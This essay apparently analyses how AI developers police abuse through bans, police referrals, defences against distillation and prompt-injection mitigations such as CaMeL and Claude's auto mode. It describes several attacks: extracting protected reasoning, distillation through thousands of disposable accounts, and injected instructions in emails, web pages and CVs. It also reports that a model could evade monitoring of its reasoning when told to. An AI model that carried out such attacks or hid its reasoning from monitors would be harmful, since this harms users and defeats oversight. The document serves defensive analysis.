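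The same article covers complaints on 7 and 8 November 2026 that OpenAI was closing accounts in large numbers. Many of the accounts were reportedly shared or used to resell access, but some users said they had done neither. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified. Most of the users it describes had received no email, and one developer had lost access to years of chats. OpenAI had made no public statement when 机器之心 published its article. Complaints on social media can't show how many accounts OpenAI closed or how many closures were mistakes.

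### What appeals reveal

Someone banned by OpenAI can appeal by email or through its support service. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users of its reasons, and users who don't know what prompted a decision will find it hard to contest. The recruiter received a form reply that ruled out any further appeal, and suspected that no human had read the case.

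Banned users can appeal through a form they reach by logging in to the closed account, and Anthropic publishes the results. In the second half of 2025, it reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, it reversed bans in about 11% of appeals. The number of appeals per ban hardly changed, so either more of the contested bans were mistakes or the company became more willing to reverse them.

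The 42,000 reversals in early 2026 are probably a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, since many people never appeal. If all 11.4 million bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million were mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of disposable accounts. The true number could be almost anywhere between the two. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff recheck a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

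### Stored conversations, and customers who opt out

Reviewers can check a flag properly only if the developer has kept the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access and requires them to keep what they see confidential.

A stored conversation can also reach people outside the company. Christakis describes a federal court order of December 2025 that made OpenAI give its opponents in a copyright case twenty million ChatGPT conversations, almost all from people with no part in the dispute. Thieves can steal stored conversations, and governments can demand them. A government can also ask a company to preserve data, which overrides the "delete" button and the temporary chats that users rely on.

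A ban doesn't necessarily erase a user's data. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says people banned from its consumer plans for breaking its usage rules can still log in to export their data or delete their account. This spares them the loss that some OpenAI users reported in November, but it means Anthropic still has their conversations.

Some business customers avoid much of this through zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts and responses. A law firm or hospital has good reasons to want one. The developer can still run a classifier on each request as it comes in and block the response. But investigators can't later reread the conversation, connect a request to one from last week, or search old traffic after learning of a new kind of abuse. They also have less evidence to check if the customer disputes a flag.

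Developers can reduce the risk by offering such agreements only to customers they have vetted. Vetting protects them against a dishonest customer but not against a thief who uses an honest customer's API key, since the thief's requests would go unrecorded too.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier but did not tell the police at the time.

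O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company's automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered referring it to the police. The reviewers banned the account, O'Leary wrote, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral. Giansante (2026) writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI to alert the police.

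She also got around the ban by using a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company discovered this account only after the authorities released her name.

Better detection would therefore not have helped much with the first account, which OpenAI had already found. It is much harder to say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police already knew the household and had once seized firearms there. The chats might show how clear the warning was, but British Columbia's attorney general, quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), says OpenAI has refused to give them to the province. The province sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to notify the authorities. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the company is also contesting the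 provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents.

OpenAI has since stopped requiring that a user mention a target, a method and a time before it considers a threat imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

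Some of these changes seem to predate the shooting, since she dated the work with experts to "several months ago" in a letter sent 16 days after the attack. If so, OpenAI had loosened its criteria without applying the new ones to cases it had already closed. Solomon said that the company would now recheck those cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to the site.

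OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including its error rates.

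In one case that OpenAI cited as a success, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have kept an innocent man in custody for almost two months, and the number of referrals would be the same in either case.

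### Should developers have to tell the police?

US law generally forbids technology companies to disclose users' conversations without a court's permission. In emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, companies may disclose them but don't have to. Canada also has no clear rule requiring AI companies to report such threats, and Giansante argues that it should. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals may have to report dangerous patients, so she sees no reason to let AI companies set their own threshold for reporting and face no penalty for getting it wrong.

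Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, makes a similar argument in The Star's article. He thinks the police should decide which threats are credible, and wants AI companies to file suspicious-activity reports as banks do. He also suspects that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer chats that might show its own product helping someone plan violence. OpenAI said it was cautious because a police interrogation can be very distressing for someone who meant no harm.

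American companies already have to report child sexual abuse material. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 of them from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. A match is strong evidence that the user has the image. When a user talks about violence, however, the false-alarm problem fully applies, because the company has to predict what that person will do.

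Privacy advocates worry about what would happen to users who are wrongly flagged. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a low reporting threshold could expose innocent users to police investigations, and that the same logic would extend to email, text messages and stored documents. He would instead make companies publish their standards and the number of reports they make. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, believes companies have an ethical duty to act on threats but opposes a legal one. He told the New York Times that a legal duty could turn companies into agents of the state, making their investigations unconstitutional searches.

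A duty to report might also backfire. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* suggests that companies might monitor less to avoid learning things they would have to act on. If they instead reported every doubtful case, the police might struggle to keep up. If OpenAI reported one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each week, it would make more than 10,000 reports a quarter, about fifty times its recent figure.

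These objections are stronger against a low threshold than against any duty at all. A narrow duty, limited to cases that trained reviewers consider serious, would have covered Tumbler Ridge if OpenAI is right about its new criteria. Geist's transparency rules would be compatible with such a duty, and without them nobody could tell whether the threshold was right. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for cases involving violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A safety advocate quoted in the article thought the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out.

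### Redesign has a price too

Changing the system can spare users from surveillance, but they may lose something else. Travellers at the Port Authority terminal could no longer make international calls from its pay phones, even if they had never dealt with a hustler. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and would give users it believes to be under 18 less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. These limits are closer to hardening than to redesign, but they also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A history student, for example, gets a less detailed answer because someone else might misuse a full one.

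Other redesigns protect users by making monitoring impossible. Christakis reports that in May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that runs its AI model inside hardware the company cannot see into. Meta can't easily leak these conversations, surrender them to a court or refer them to the police. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a service like that, the company running it would have had nothing to flag. The model could still refuse dangerous requests, since refusing doesn't require a log, but nobody at the company would know who kept making them.

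## Can account bans stop the copying of AI models?

Bans can interrupt the copying of an AI model, but no developer has shown that they can stop it. A lab that trains its own model on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation, can usually replace the accounts it loses. So in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began limiting what a copier can get from a working account. This makes distillation the clearest case so far of AI developers using both bans and redesign against the same abuse.

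### Thousands of disposable accounts

The three Chinese labs that Anthropic accused in February 2026 used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, who mixed the labs' requests with other customers' requests.

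Banning an account prevents only its future exchanges. The labs averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had closed every account after 100, the labs would have needed 160,000 accounts to collect the same amount. At a hypothetical price of $20 per account, that would raise the cost from $480,000 to $3.2 million, a significant expense that a well-funded lab could probably still afford.

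Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying Claude and had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A company that can switch that fast can probably replace banned accounts quickly too.

The US government made similar accusations in an April White House memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They found that the companies spread their requests over several providers and switched automatically to another route when a provider tried to block them, so displacement required no human decision.

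The agencies recommended better detection and more information sharing between companies. They also suggested that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. That would be a form of hardening, and the agencies acknowledge that the Chinese companies already check for such countermeasures. Customers suspected by mistake would also get slightly worse answers and might never find out, so they wouldn't know to appeal as they would after a ban.

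### The July campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the working that a model produces before its answer. OpenAI says that the operators manipulated their interactions with the models and did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations.

According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests fitting the same pattern from more than 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation. The company isn't sure whether all this activity was connected.

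Over those two days, users averaged about four requests each, fewer than many people send in one sitting. A per-account usage limit would not have caught them. OpenAI noticed the campaign only when it compared requests across thousands of accounts.

The bans seem to have ended the campaign before OpenAI had fixed the weakness behind it. In August, outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI, which says other companies' models have it too. By the end of September, OpenAI had fixed the bug, tightened its controls on new accounts and expanded its monitoring. So the bans were probably a fairly good stopgap, though another group that discovered the same weakness in August might have been able to start a new campaign with fresh accounts.

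### Was it Moonshot?

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this, and it told him it was withholding further details "for security reasons". He asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply. Publishing the details may well help the next copier, but outsiders can't verify the attribution without them.

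Anthropic gave more detail about its own case in February. It said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such evidence could be convincing, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

The dispute became more political in July, when the US government accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi K3 model. Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation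 a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

Parts of the advisory are specific enough to check, and some of them look doubtful. The NSA, CISA and FBI list the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two models of its own, one of which came out in early 2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out only in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so no ban could have stopped Moonshot from using it.

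The copying may still have happened despite these errors. Two developers and the US government have accused Moonshot, and the developers can see their own logs. But the accusations are not fully independent, because the accusers share information, and both developers would benefit from restrictions on a cheaper rival.

The doubts matter more for sanctions than for account bans. A developer can ban a network of accounts knowing only that they are breaking its rules. US officials have threatened sanctions against Chinese companies, and OpenAI supports legislation to make such sanctions possible. Sanctions would require someone to establish who was behind the accounts, and there is less public evidence for that than for any other part of the accusation.

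### What OpenAI changed

On 23 July, the day before the suspicious requests peaked, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could also help solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Four months later, OpenAI explained its approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its defences combine policing, hardening and one narrow redesign.

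OpenAI took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, and the pace increased significantly over the summer, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). Investigators look for links between accounts and act against a whole group at once. OpenAI also shares signs of copying with other developers.

New usage rules took effect on the same day as the announcement. According to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the rules forbid customers to use OpenAI's models to produce or select training data for a competing model, or to grade its answers. They also forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by someone who isn't training a model. Businesses that resell direct access to the models now need OpenAI's approval. This last rule should make enforcement easier, because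 OpenAI can ban an unapproved reseller without proving what the reseller's customers did with the answers. Telephone companies wanted a law against possessing blue boxes for much the same reason.

OpenAI trained its models on attacks that had worked before, so that they would refuse to reveal their reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. It also runs classifiers on incoming requests and on everything the model sends out, not just the final answer. Both defences depend on recognising an attack, so an unusual enough attack may get through.

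The redesign changes the API. During a long task, a model draws on reasoning from its earlier steps. In GPT-6.2, the API ties this reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone alters an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI has also stopped older models with weaker protection from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

Like the telephone network's separate signaling path, this works without anyone having to identify the abuser or guess at a motive. But it removes much less of the opportunity for abuse. Callers could no longer reach the control signals at all, whereas an AI model can still draw on its reasoning when it writes an answer, which goes straight to the user. OpenAI presumably still has to rely mainly on training and classifiers to protect reasoning about the current request.

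The change also affects honest developers. Many applications save space by replacing old messages with a summary or shortening the results of earlier steps, and the API now treats these edits like any others. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which takes longer, costs the customer more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation rather than rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations without losing the reasoning that follows.

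日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic introduced similar measures on 12 October, including a two-stage classifier. Anthropic said these cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its platform by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It acknowledged that some developers had to rebuild parts of their software and that customers still pay for requests it blocks. OpenAI's November document gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests, so the two companies' measures are hard to compare.

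### Six attacking models

OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models try to extract protected reasoning. They could see only what an outside user would see, and they changed their approach according to how the target responded. These were their average success rates:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
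| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Success fell by a factor of 270 for earlier requests, but only by a factor of about 25 for current ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the API change mainly protects earlier reasoning, but the test can't confirm it because the newer model also differs from the older one in its training and classifiers. OpenAI would have to switch off one defence at a time to find out.

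GPT-6 Astra, the older model, came out in September, after OpenAI had banned the users behind the July campaign, yet more than half of the attacks on its earlier reasoning succeeded in the test. The bans removed many copiers but did not make the next model any harder to copy from. OpenAI has since begun to add some of the improved safeguards to GPT-6 Astra.

### Why bans still matter

A success rate of 0.2% sounds close to zero, but what a copier takes away also depends on the number of attempts:

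expected successes = number of attempts × success rate

Suppose a campaign makes 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests, matching the number of requests OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July. It would succeed 8,640 times at a success rate of 54.0%, but only 32 times at 0.2%. To reach 8,640 successes at the lower rate, the operators would need 4.32 million attempts, or more than a million accounts if each account again made only four.

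The new defences make each attempt less likely to succeed, and bans reduce the number of attempts. Without bans, a patient copier could keep going until it had enough, even if only one attempt in 500 worked. If bans stopped nine-tenths of the attempts, the 32 successes would fall to about three. The defences also make bans more effective, because a copier has to send far more requests to get the same amount of reasoning, which gives investigators more chances to notice a pattern.

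This calculation doesn't estimate what the July operators obtained. The 16,000 figure counts attempts, and the operators were working before GPT-6 Astra came out. The calculation also equates one request with one of OpenAI's test attacks, which may have taken several requests.

The most doubtful assumption is that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every attack has a tiny chance of working, or that one in 500 uses a method that always works and the rest always fail. In the second case, a copier who found that method could succeed with it thousands of times before OpenAI noticed and fixed the gap. That makes monitoring even more important, because it is the only way OpenAI would learn that the defence had failed.

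Human attackers might also do better than the six models, particularly with months to prepare. They might do worse, but a lab with a strong commercial interest in the result would presumably use its own AI models.

### What the answers give away

Even if OpenAI could protect its models' reasoning perfectly, their ordinary answers would still be useful for copying. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, calls the original model the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student". OpenAI tested how much more a student learns from the teacher's full reasoning than from the summaries users normally see.

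It started with two copies of the same student model. The teacher, a model of about GPT-6 Astra's level, worked through programming and defensive security tasks. One student learned from summaries of its reasoning and the other from the complete text. Both then had a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for correct answers. These are their scores on two cybersecurity tests when they could use the most computing effort:

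| Test | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full reasoning clearly helped here, but not under every condition. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries did better when both had to work with a small budget. It scored 18.0% against 13.6% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. OpenAI concluded that a large quantity of full reasoning would teach a student skills that go beyond the original tasks, and that protecting it therefore limits what a copier gains. OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training methods. Because it has a commercial reason to keep its reasoning secret,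 an independent version of this experiment would be valuable.

The same scores show the limits of hiding the reasoning, since a copier that never saw it would still have gained something. After reinforcement learning, the student that had seen only summaries reached 73% of the other student's score on one test and 80% on the second. Some of that came from the reinforcement learning and from what the student already knew, and 日本時事新聞 doesn't give a score for a student with no teacher.

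CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, explains that a model's responses reflect its abilities, so they can be used to improve another model even without a leak, and a copier can choose which skills to copy by choosing what to ask. Much of the copying Anthropic saw in February targeted particular skills, including coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a student model can learn from the grades even without explanations.

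No change to the API can prevent copying without removing the product, because the good answers customers pay for are also good training material. Some customers have permission to use them that way, since OpenAI offers distillation tools to businesses. Developers can make copying slower and more expensive, and they can hide the model's reasoning, but to protect the answers themselves they still have to find out who is collecting them and why.

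### Who gets to read the reasoning

Andrew O'Shei, an AI and robotics specialist, argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that hiding a model's reasoning hurts paying customers. He says they need to see an AI agent's reasoning because it is often the first sign that the agent has stopped following instructions. If they can't see it, a faulty agent may run for longer and do more damage before anyone stops it.

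OpenAI partly agrees about the value of reasoning. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company thinks monitors may learn more from a model's reasoning than from its actions and final outputs alone. OpenAI also says that keeping reasoning useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research. But OpenAI's staff and systems can read the full reasoning, while its customers get a summary and have to trust that it includes anything that would have worried them.

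This situation predates the November changes. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1-preview model in 2024 and, as Landymore reported in Futurism, threatened to ban users who tried to get at it. Customers can still restrict what an agent does by limiting its permissions and requiring approval for risky actions. Even the full reasoning is an imperfect guide, since GPT-6 Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that it could evade monitoring when researchers told it to.

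O'Shei accepts that reasoning isn't always reliable, but his objection still holds despite these replies, because a warning sign that sometimes fails is still useful, especially to a customer whose agent can delete files or spend money. However, copiers want the same text. OpenAI could show it only to vetted customers, but a thief with a vetted customer's API key would get it too.

A copier needs reasoning from thousands of tasks, while a customer investigating an accident may need it from only one. OpenAI could probably release the full reasoning for a single failed task without helping a competitor much. The customer could then find out what went wrong, but the reasoning would come too late to stop the agent, which is what O'Shei wants it for.

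## Why can account bans not stop prompt injection, and could a redesign?

A prompt injection attacker doesn't need an account with the AI developer, unlike someone trying to copy a hosted model, who has to use the developer's service. The attacker only has to put instructions where someone else's AI system will read them, such as in an email or on a web page.

Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to find Bob's address in the last email she received and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. But that email is from a stranger, and it contains an instruction for AI assistants to write to a different address. The model receives Ana's request and the email as one text, and may act on both. The attacker needed only an ordinary email address, so the only account the developer could ban is Ana's, and the attacker could try somebody else.

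Enforcement can even penalize the target of an attack by accident. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, describes a 2026 challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to get an AI assistant to reveal a secret. None succeeded, but Google suspended an account, apparently the assistant's rather than an attacker's, because of all the incoming email.

A ban can occasionally affect the attacker. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, that sent the victim's files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Anthropic could close such an account, but an attacker who found another way to get the files out wouldn't need one.

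Monitoring helps more than bans do against prompt injection. David C recommends that operators of AI systems log inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers probably need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. Operators can then find the weakness, though they may be able to trace the attack only to a web page or a disposable email address.

### Schneier's comparison

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2024 that prompt injection and blue boxes both exploit the use of a single path for commands and data. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but without separating commands from data, it could stop only particular tricks. The developers of a language model can likewise block each attack once they know about it, but there will always be others. Schneier concluded that nobody can yet separate commands from data in a model as engineers did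 in the phone network, because responding to data is what makes a model useful. He expects defences to be piecemeal until researchers find a way.

He is right about the shared channel. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inherently marks any of that text as an instruction. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, also compares prompt injection to the telephone tones. Its author had seen no equivalent of the parameterised queries that protect SQL databases.

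Schneier writes that nobody can separate a model's data from its commands because models modify themselves in response to their input. That is true of training, but a model's parameters don't change when it reads an email. His conclusion still holds, because the email has to affect what the model writes for the model to find Bob's address in it.

The comparison with the telephone network breaks down because almost any sentence can be a command to a language model, whereas the network's commands were a small set of tones that a detector could recognize. People can also mistake text they should check for instructions they should follow. CERT.at recalls a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check the email, but the secretary followed its instructions.

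Users also sometimes want an AI agent to follow instructions in the data it reads, whereas telephone callers never wanted the person at the other end to place calls for them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted test requests by how much they left to outside material. One request told the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. When requests left the choice of action open like this, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time without any defence, compared with at most 63.9% for more specific requests.

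The new signaling channel ran between switches, not between the telephone and the switch as Schneier describes, so callers could still control the network, but only by dialing a number. AI developers might similarly leave the model as it is and restrict what the software around it will do. Schneier's essay mentions such restrictions only briefly. A year later, in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) wrote that one design of this kind, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, seemed like an important advance.

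### Making a model harder to fool

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that Ana's request outranks anything in an email. Newer models seem harder to fool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 attack tests on several models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. They caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity.

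Ranking by source works only if the model can identify where text came from. Researchers including Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui found in 2026 that models identify the source largely from the text's style and wording, and much less from the tags developers put around it. When they rewrote attacks in a different style with the same meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, according to Willison. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, which quotes MIT Technology Review, reports the researchers' view that no amount of training will fully solve this.

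A filter tries to remove suspicious text before the model reads it. Many filters that stop the fixed attacks in a benchmark have failed against attackers who adapt to the filter. Filters can also remove text that the agent needs. Two of the filters Ma and colleagues tested reduced success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code, its programming agent, checks actions instead of incoming text. Before each action, a separate classifier reviews the conversation and blocks the action if it goes beyond the user's request or seems to come from hostile text. Willison reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026 and published two tests. In one, 1,053 paid testers each received a clearly dangerous command among routine requests for permission. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.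 In the other, an outside firm made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded.

That result is impressive, but it can't rule out a low success rate for attacks. If one attempt in 250 worked, 720 independent attempts would all fail about 6% of the time, and these attempts covered only 72 scenarios. As with copying, many low-effort attempts can make up for a low success rate. At 0.1%, an email sent to 100,000 assistants would fool about 100 of them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%.

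Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison agreed with a reader that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the attacker's website. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

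An injected instruction can steal private data only if the assistant has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and thinks outside communication is the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It uses fixed rules instead of relying on a model that an attacker could manipulate. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. The mode is also optional, which Willison takes as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't fully protect against data theft.

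Fixed rules can have gaps too. Claude's web tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that an attacker could use those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened. This fix is more durable than teaching a classifier to recognise Paul's web page, because it blocks every attack that relies on such links.

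David C describes a stricter rule from an online discussion involving Willison. A model that reads text from someone should have only that person's privileges. Ana's assistant then could not send email from her account after reading a stranger's message. She would be safe, but Bob would get no reminder. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a set of designs that involve this kind of loss because they deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

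### How CaMeL handles Ana's request

CaMeL tries to keep more of the assistant's usefulness by separating the model that reads the email from the one that decides what to do. Willison had proposed a version of this in 2023. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs the plan and keeps track of where every piece of data came from. Ana's request would pass through it like this:

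1. A "privileged" model sees Ana's request but not her email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends him the reminder.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
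5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the policy allows email only to known addresses and this one is unknown, it can ask Ana to approve it.

A request for Ana's private files in the stranger's email has no effect, because the program has no step that sends them. The privileged model never receives the request, and the quarantined model can't add a step. The quarantined model could still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL has the labels and policies because Willison's original design had no protection against that.

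Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in teams of agents, where one agent delegates parts of a task to others. They left out the security policies and tested only the separation of planning from reading. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL between agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
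| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In every attack that got past CaMeL, one agent put untrusted text into its message to another, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. This was the same in-band signaling problem, but between agents. The version in the last column sends instructions and data separately whenever one agent calls another.

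### What CaMeL costs, and what it leaves open

CaMeL makes agents less capable because the privileged model has to write the whole program before any model has read the data. On a separate set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planners may reduce it further. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced ordinary task success more than any other defence on four of five models.

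*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a larger loss of usefulness. In its tests, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let few attacks through. The tests used an adapted version of CaMeL, whose performance depends heavily on setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, had to add descriptions of what each tool returns before CaMeL performed reasonably.

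Some tasks don't fit the design. If Ana asks her assistant to do whatever is on a to-do list, nobody can write the program without reading the list. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a milder form of this problem, since the planner has to prepare for many things that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 in a simpler benchmark. The paper's adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add new actions, but misleading images or text on the screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan.

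CaMeL also can't guarantee that the quarantined model reads correctly. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter wants a score, which has to come from a model that reads the CV. CaMeL could stop the instruction from making the system send emails or delete rival applications, but the instruction could still raise the applicant's score.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. When a policy refers a decision to the user, the protection depends on the user's attention. In Anthropic's test, 86.4% of people failed to refuse a dangerous command, which suggests that user approval is a weak safeguard if requests are frequent.

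Later work tries to reduce these burdens. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the privileged model's program before it runs. Their software maps the paths the program could take and tests them against rules such as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount an outsider could have supplied. If a program breaks the rule, the software shows the model where, so the model can rewrite the program before it runs. The check sometimes rejects safe programs.

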